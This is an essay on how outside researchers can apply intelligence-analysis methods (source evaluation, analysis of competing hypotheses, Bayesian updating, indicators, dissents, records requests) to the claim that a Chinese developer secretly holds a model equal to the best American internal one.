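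Even a source that meets these conditions can be badly wrong. In early 1960 the CIA had far better access than any outsider, and unlike the Air Force it had no missile programs to fund. It was estimating something countable, and its figures had gone through a review in which other agencies recorded their dissents. The main estimate for mid-1963 was 350 to 450 Soviet launchers and the Air Force predicted 640, but the true number was 91.

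## Writing an assessment without secret sources

The CIA's estimate of Soviet missiles was wrong despite a careful procedure. Following such a procedure doesn't guarantee the right answer, but it makes mistakes easier to find. An outsider can follow nearly all the steps expected of intelligence analysts and can also publish the reasoning, so a stranger may point out a mistake within a day instead of 50 years later.

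The steps are to ask a question that events can settle, list the sources, separate facts from assumptions, compare rival explanations, give a probability, say what would change it, and record who disagrees. *Development and Content Validation of the Analysis Support Guide* (Dhami and Careless, 2021) cites research showing that analysts don't routinely work in a logical order. The example throughout is the claim that a Chinese developer holds an unreleased model equal to the best American internal model.

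### A question that events can settle

As worded, the claim is too vague to check. "Equal" could mean equal at coding, at hacking or at everything. "Holds" could include a model that is half-trained or stolen from an American company. The best American internal model is also a secret. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an unreleased model better than Claude Mythos 5, and other American companies may have something even better.

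A more precise version would be "On December 5, 2026, did any company based in China have a working model, trained or stolen, that would have matched the best internal model of any American company on most of a fixed set of tests in coding, mathematics, research and hacking?" The researcher also has to choose the tests and a deadline for settling the question, such as the end of 2028. By then the companies may have released or described the models they had in December 2026. If nothing has come out, the researcher should record the result as "unresolved" rather than count it as a correct "no".

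The question may never be resolved, so it helps to add one that will be, such as whether CAISI will find by June 30, 2027 that a released Chinese model matches the best released American one in overall ability. The answer won't settle the original question, but a researcher who publishes a dozen such forecasts will build a record that readers can check.

### Sources and their motives

ODNI tells analysts to describe a source's access, expertise, motives and possible bias, as well as the age of the information and the chance of deception. An outsider can do the same in a sentence or two for each source.

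- Anthropic has direct knowledge of its own internal models. It benefits from looking both candid and ahead. Gizchina's article links to a post on Weibo, a Chinese social network, so a careful researcher would read Anthropic's risk report before relying on it.
- CAISI can test released Chinese models as much as it likes but has shown no access to hidden ones. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro only with publicly released American models. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls and would like them to look effective.
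- Moonshot knows what it has not released, and it also sells subscriptions. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3, the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Moonshot chose the benchmarks.
- Another Chinese company claimed in June that its cybersecurity model matched Mythos. As *Chinese and Japanese companies launch AI models* (2026) points out, Washington had cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models two weeks earlier, so there was suddenly a market for a substitute.
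- Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, probably has better access to Chinese labs than anyone else on this list. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, reported that he had named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure. A security minister gains from public alarm, and he would hardly advertise a secret Chinese model.
- Alex Stamos, whose suspicion about private Chinese models Axios quoted, described no access to any.

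Only Moonshot and Chen are likely to know about a hidden Chinese model, so the six entries are not six pieces of evidence for or against the claim. Neither Moonshot nor Chen has mentioned such a model.

Government analysts also have to write source notes under a separate directive, ICD 206. *Show Your Work*, by pangearesearch, adapts the directive's rules for people outside government. One of them forbids adding references only to show how much the analyst has read.

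### Facts and assumptions

Two reported facts are that most Chinese labs publish their weights and that they have much less compute. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes publishing weights as part of an all-in national approach to open AI. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined.

To conclude from these facts that no Chinese lab has an equal model, the researcher has to assume that a lab with so little compute can't catch up. That assumption could be wrong if a lab found a training method that needs much less compute. The comparison also leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which are far richer than MiniMax and Zhipu.

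A second assumption is that nobody has stolen an American model. Qué!'s *China podría haber accedido al modelo de IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026) relayed a report by the news site Semafor that China might have gained access to Mythos. "Access" could mean that someone used the model through a borrowed account, which is very different from having a copy of it. If someone had copied the weights, the shortage of compute would hardly matter, since running a model takes far less compute than training it.

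### Comparing rival explanations

Intelligence agencies often teach a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their first idea. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and scores how well each piece of evidence fits each one, from 2 (strongly for) to −2 (strongly against). The analyst then drops any evidence that fits all the explanations equally well, adds up only the negative scores for each explanation, and chooses the one with the fewest points against it.

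The scores below are one reasonable set for the Chinese model.

| Explanation | Released Chinese models trail by months | Chinese labs have less compute | Chinese officials fear US models | Moonshot held back a better hacking model | Points against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese lab is hiding an equal model | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −4 |
| Labs hide better models, but none is equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
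| Labs hide almost nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The officials' fear gets only −1 in the top row because a country with an equal model would still have to worry about American hackers. Chen's article reports this fear, and so does *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026), which reported in August that China privately feared this one American model that it couldn't use. The table omits Moonshot's own benchmark results because the company would probably have published similar scores under any of the three explanations.

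The middle explanation fits the evidence best, but partly because it is vague. It covers a hidden model anywhere from one week to nearly a year ahead of the released one, so almost no evidence could count against it.

The scoring has other weaknesses. Suppose one explanation has four strong pieces of evidence for it and one strong piece against, while another has almost no evidence except one weak point against. The first scores −2 and the second −1, so the explanation with hardly any support ranks higher. The scoring also leaves out how likely each explanation was at the start, and it can count the same thing twice. In this table, the shortage of compute is probably one reason the released models trail, so the top row's −4 overstates the case against a hidden equal.

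### What experiments found about the method

Heuer's original text, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls the procedure "surprisingly effective" and "proven". The experiments since then have been much less encouraging.

In one of them, 50 British intelligence analysts read about a detained man from an invented region with four tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and had to estimate the probability that he belonged to each one. Half of them had just learned Heuer's method and had to use it. Their probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average, while those of the untrained analysts were off by 21. That difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the method helped. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but they came to 177 in the trained group and 154 in the other.

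The trained analysts were much better at telling which traits were informative, but this didn't make their answers more accurate. Dhami et al. (2019) examined the analysts' written work and found that the trained group had skipped some steps, and that the evidence on whether the method reduced bias was mixed. Four in five of the untrained analysts made a similar table without being told to, so the experiment is a better test of the training than of the table.

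The puzzle supplied exact percentages, which real intelligence questions never do, so the method might work better on messier problems. But in another experiment, the version that Britain's Cabinet Office taught did not significantly reduce the share of people who favoured evidence for their first idea. That bias may also be less common than Heuer feared. In a test of 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets, about two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides.

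Two easy changes look more promising. When researchers adjusted each British analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 percent, the average error fell by about a third. In a separate experiment with 161 students and staff at a British university, people were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when the explanations were in rows and the evidence in columns, as in the table above. Heuer's usual layout puts the evidence in rows and the explanations in columns.

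A researcher can still use the table to find out which evidence separates the explanations. The probability has to come from somewhere else.

### What finding nothing is worth

Suppose the researcher initially gives the claim a 10 percent chance. The best public record comes from Epoch AI, whose index shows an American model at the frontier continuously since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

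An old rule for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For the three years from 2023 to 2025, that gives a chance of one in five. But counting the same period as 12 quarters gives one in 14, and counting it as 36 months gives one in 38. The record alone therefore supports anything from 3 to 20 percent, and it covers only released models. The 10 percent is a judgment that gives weight to the lag and the shortage of compute but allows for theft or a large hidden effort.

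The researcher then looks for outside signs of a hidden model, such as a leak, unexplained chip purchases, a strong team that has stopped publishing, or cyberattacks that no known model could have carried out. The search finds nothing. If the claim is true, secrecy would hide all such signs 80 percent of the time. If it is false, no sign would appear 95 percent of the time, since the other 5 percent allows for false alarms. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives:

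(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.080 / 0.935 ≈ 8.6%

Out of 1,000 situations like this one, the claim would be true in 100, and the researcher would find nothing in 80 of those. It would be false in the other 900, and the researcher would find nothing in 855 of those. So the claim would be true in 80 of the 935 situations in which the researcher finds nothing.

The estimate barely changes because the researcher expected to find nothing whether or not the claim was true. Finding a sign would have changed it much more. Signs appear in 20 of the 100 true cases and 45 of the 900 false ones, so the estimate would have risen to 31 percent, though the claim would still probably be false.

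| Change in the assumptions | Estimate after finding no sign |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6% |
| Secrecy hides the signs 95% of the time | 10% |
| Secrecy hides the signs 50% of the time | 5.5% |
| Secrecy hides the signs 20% of the time | 2.3% |
| If the claim is false, no sign appears only 70% of the time | 11.3% |
| The researcher starts at 3% | 2.5% |
| The researcher starts at 30% | 26.5% |

How well a lab can keep a secret depends on what it is hiding. A lack of public evidence is a decent reason to doubt that a lab has a project that needs a huge new data centre, but almost no reason to doubt that it is running a stolen model on ordinary servers.

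The 11.3 percent is correct, though it looks like a mistake. If companies with nothing to hide often start rumours about secret breakthroughs, while a company with a real secret keeps quiet, then silence is slight evidence of a secret breakthrough.

Repeating a search that found nothing adds little evidence, because the secrecy that made the first search fail would probably make the others fail too. Four independent searches that each found nothing would lower the estimate from 10 to 5.3 percent, but reading the same forums every week for a month counts as little more than one search.

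The researcher can now write that a Chinese developer is very unlikely (about 9 percent) to hold such a model. Writing "8.6 percent" would suggest more precision than the invented inputs have. A separate sentence should give the confidence level, which is low because so little is known about unreleased models in either country.

### What would change the judgment, and who disagrees

ICD 203 asks analysts to name indicators, which are events that would change a judgment if detected. It's best to choose them in advance, because after an event almost any news can seem to fit the judgment. A good indicator would rarely occur if the judgment were false.

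A company's boast about a secret model is a poor one. If companies would boast 30 percent of the time when the claim is true and 25 percent when it is false, a boast raises the estimate only from 8.6 to about 10 percent. But suppose an independent tester reported that an unreleased Chinese model had matched the newest American ones. If that had a 10 percent chance of happening when the claim is true and a 0.2 percent chance when it is false, the estimate would jump to more than 80 percent. (These figures are invented too.)

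Some indicators should lower the estimate. For example, if every model that Chinese companies release in the first half of 2027 is worse than what American companies had in December 2026, it becomes less plausible that China has a hidden equal, because someone would have had to withhold a very valuable product for months.

The last step is to record disagreement. Suppose two colleagues review the draft. Dana puts the chance at 3 percent because of the shortage of compute, and Eli puts it at 25 percent because he thinks a theft is quite possible. Their average is 14 percent, which neither of them believes. Printing both figures with the reasons is more useful because it shows readers that the disagreement is about the security of American labs, which they may know more about than either colleague.

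### What academics and intelligence analysts can borrow

Most academics would find parts of this procedure strange, because they normally choose questions their data can answer and may decline to publish if the data are poor. An intelligence analyst has to answer the official's question by the deadline with whatever is available. Academic papers often end by calling for more research, but under ICD 203, analysts should not avoid a difficult judgment for fear of being wrong.

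AI governance researchers could usefully put the main message first, state probabilities, list indicators and print dissents, as intelligence assessments do. They could also say whether a judgment has changed since the last publication and why. A think tank that estimated China's lag at 12 months in one report and 4 months in the next should say whether China narrowed the gap or the think tank changed its method.

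Australia's Office of National Intelligence goes further. Its analysts go back to their key judgments after a year, check whether they still hold and defend the work to a senior manager, as CENTRA Technology's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020) describes. The reviews take time away from new work and can make analysts care only about the key judgments. An AI research group with six staff could do something similar in an afternoon. (The CENTRA report is unclassified but marked for American officials. An Australian professional body has put it online.)

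Agencies have at least as much to learn from academics. Researchers publish their data and methods so that others can repeat the work, and they test a technique before recommending it widely. The agencies taught Heuer's method for years with very little evidence that it improved accuracy.

### Archives, records requests and hearings

An outsider can lawfully get a good deal of official material, though seldom anything that settles a current question about a Chinese lab.

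Declassified archives are best for learning how analysts reason and how often they are wrong. The CIA's online reading room contains millions of pages, including many old estimates. American agencies normally have to declassify records of historical value after 25 years, with exceptions for material such as human sources' names. A CIA paper from 2026 on Moonshot might therefore come out in 2051. Officials can choose to release documents sooner, which makes early releases a biased sample. Gabbard set up a team to declassify old intelligence files, but Palmer reports that ODNI removed it under Clayton because officials considered the work wasteful. The agencies' ordinary declassification reviews are separate, so historians may not lose much.

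The Freedom of Information Act lets almost anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency is supposed to decide within 20 working days, though intelligence agencies often take months or years. It can withhold properly classified information, trade secrets and internal advice, and the CIA doesn't have to search most of its operational files. An agency may also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. Agencies give this answer routinely, including when they have nothing, so it doesn't suggest that a record exists. A requester who is refused can appeal and then sue. Congress is exempt from the law, as are MI5, MI6 and GCHQ from Britain's equivalent.

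A request for "all records on Chinese AI" will probably produce a long delay and little else. It would be better to ask the Commerce Department for the final scoring rules that CAISI used in its July 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2, because those rules must exist and the office that holds them isn't a spy agency. Training manuals, contracts and finished unclassified studies are also good targets. Such requests made public the National Intelligence University's critical paper on confidence levels and the 2025 memo on Tren de Aragua. For a particular classified document, a researcher can instead ask for a mandatory declassification review, which requires the agency to consider whether each part still needs protection.

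Hearings are faster. Committees post prepared statements and often publish officials' written answers to members' follow-up questions. Those answers can be more useful than the hearing itself because someone has had time to check them. Researchers can suggest questions to committee staff, who often welcome good ones. If an official replies that the subject is better discussed in a closed session, a listener can conclude only that the answer might be classified.

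### Talking to analysts and officials

American intelligence rules encourage analysts to talk to outsiders. ODNI's *Analytic Outreach* (ICD 205, 2013) calls open contact with outside experts an "essential intelligence activity". The experts can be American or foreign, and agencies may pay them. Analysts who use what they learn in a finished product are supposed to say that it came from outreach. Experts need a clearance only if the conversation involves secrets.

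Under the directive, outreach excludes asking an expert, directly or by implication, to collect information for intelligence purposes. A researcher who explains a published Moonshot paper to an analyst is taking part in outreach. If the analyst suggests that the researcher ask a friend at Moonshot over dinner in Beijing what the lab is training next, that is collection, and other rules apply. The researcher should refuse, because the friend could go to prison. The directive acknowledges that even ordinary outreach can carry significant risks for the outsider, and analysts need to coordinate before they approach foreigners or hold meetings abroad.

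The exchange is usually one-sided. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Tells Analysts to Establish Broader Outside Ties*, a comment on the 2008 version of the directive, argued that trust is impossible without some reciprocity. It cited the CIA's refusal to give the public even unclassified reports from its Open Source Center.

The 2013 text still appears on the Federation of American Scientists' list of current directives, but there are fewer people to carry it out. In August 2025 ODNI announced that Gabbard was abolishing the External Research Council and the Strategic Futures Group, which it accused of putting partisan priorities into intelligence. The directive makes the chairman of the National Intelligence Council the chief adviser on outreach, but the Council has been badly short of staff. A researcher may do better to approach an agency's outreach coordinator, whom the directive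 requires every agency to have.

Some officials will discuss a judgment but can't reveal the sources. Several questions can help without asking for any:

1. Is this a coordinated judgment, one agency's view or your own?
2. Does it compare released models or internal ones, and as of what date?
3. How likely is it, and how confident are the analysts?
4. Does any agency disagree?
5. Has the judgment changed, and was that because of new information or new reasoning?
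6. Could someone reach the same conclusion from public evidence?
7. What would change your mind?

For the claim about a hidden Chinese model, the second question is the most revealing, because intelligence agencies don't normally study American internal models.

Officials may refuse to answer for reasons unrelated to AI. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and revoked clearances are teaching intelligence officers that only silence will protect their jobs. ODNI lists referring leak cases for criminal investigation among its achievements. Pressing an official for details could end that person's career or worse, so a researcher should agree with them at the start on what can be published and how to describe the source.

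### Leaked documents and planted stories

A leaked document may be genuine, forged or a mixture of the two. After American military papers appeared online in 2023, someone circulated an altered copy of one page with a lower figure for Russian deaths. A genuine page can also mislead if the dissenting view is on the next page and the reader doesn't have it.

Leaked documents also usually remain classified. The government has rarely prosecuted people for publishing them, but Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information. Anyone who holds a clearance or wants one could get into trouble just for downloading such a file. A researcher who receives one unexpectedly should talk to a lawyer before copying it or sending it to colleagues, and should consider whether publishing it would expose a source.

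An authorised leak can be more dangerous to the researcher's judgment because it is flattering and often accurate but incomplete. On September 8, 2002, The New York Times published the claim about Iraq's aluminium tubes, citing unnamed officials and leaving out the Energy Department's doubts. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the story on television that same morning, presenting the government's own claim to the public as if it were the newspaper's finding.

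An AI researcher who publishes a claim from a private briefing on Chinese models could end up in the Times's position, because an official who later cited the paper would seem to have independent support for it. To prevent this, the researcher can state in the paper that officials supplied the claim, ask them what they left out, and check it with someone from an agency or company that would lose if people believed it. If none of this is possible, it is better to leave the claim out.

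### A faulty paragraph and a corrected one

The following paragraph is invented, but every piece of evidence in it has a real basis in news reports from 2026.

> Intelligence now confirms that China has taken the lead in AI. The Five Eyes have warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months", and Chinese progress caught US agencies off guard. Kimi K3 has wiped out America's advantage, and experts say China has even better models in private. Washington must launch a crash program before it is too late.

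The Five Eyes warning was about how soon AI could cripple governments and businesses through cyberattacks, and it applies to American models too. It contains nothing about a Chinese lead. Axios claimed, without citing a source, that the agencies were surprised, but only that China had got closer. Axios' June article describes the warning as new that week, while its *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) dates it to April, so a careful writer would check the bulletin itself.

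The sentence about Kimi K3 turns Axios's "all but erased" into "wiped out". Axios based its claim on K3's first place in a test of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a program that users see. On hacking tests, UK AISI and CAISI found K3 significantly behind the newest leading models. The "experts" are one person, Stamos, who was speculating. Even if the rest were true, it wouldn't justify the demand for a crash program, which also depends on whether a race would make everyone less safe.

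A corrected version might read:

> Public evidence does not show that China leads in AI. In 2026 CAISI found leading Chinese models six to eight months behind released American ones in overall ability, though the gap was smaller in some fields. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. None of these tests covers unreleased models. It is very unlikely (about 9 percent) that a Chinese developer holds an unreleased model equal to the best American internal one. Confidence in this estimate is low because little is known about unreleased models in either country. One reviewer puts the chance at 25 percent because a stolen model would need no training. No intelligence agency has published a judgment on this. An independent test of an unreleased Chinese model could change this assessment.

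The corrected paragraph is about twice as long, and an editor may want to cut it. If only one sentence can stay, it should be "Released Chinese models trail American ones by some months, and nobody outside the labs and perhaps a few agencies knows how the unreleased ones compare."
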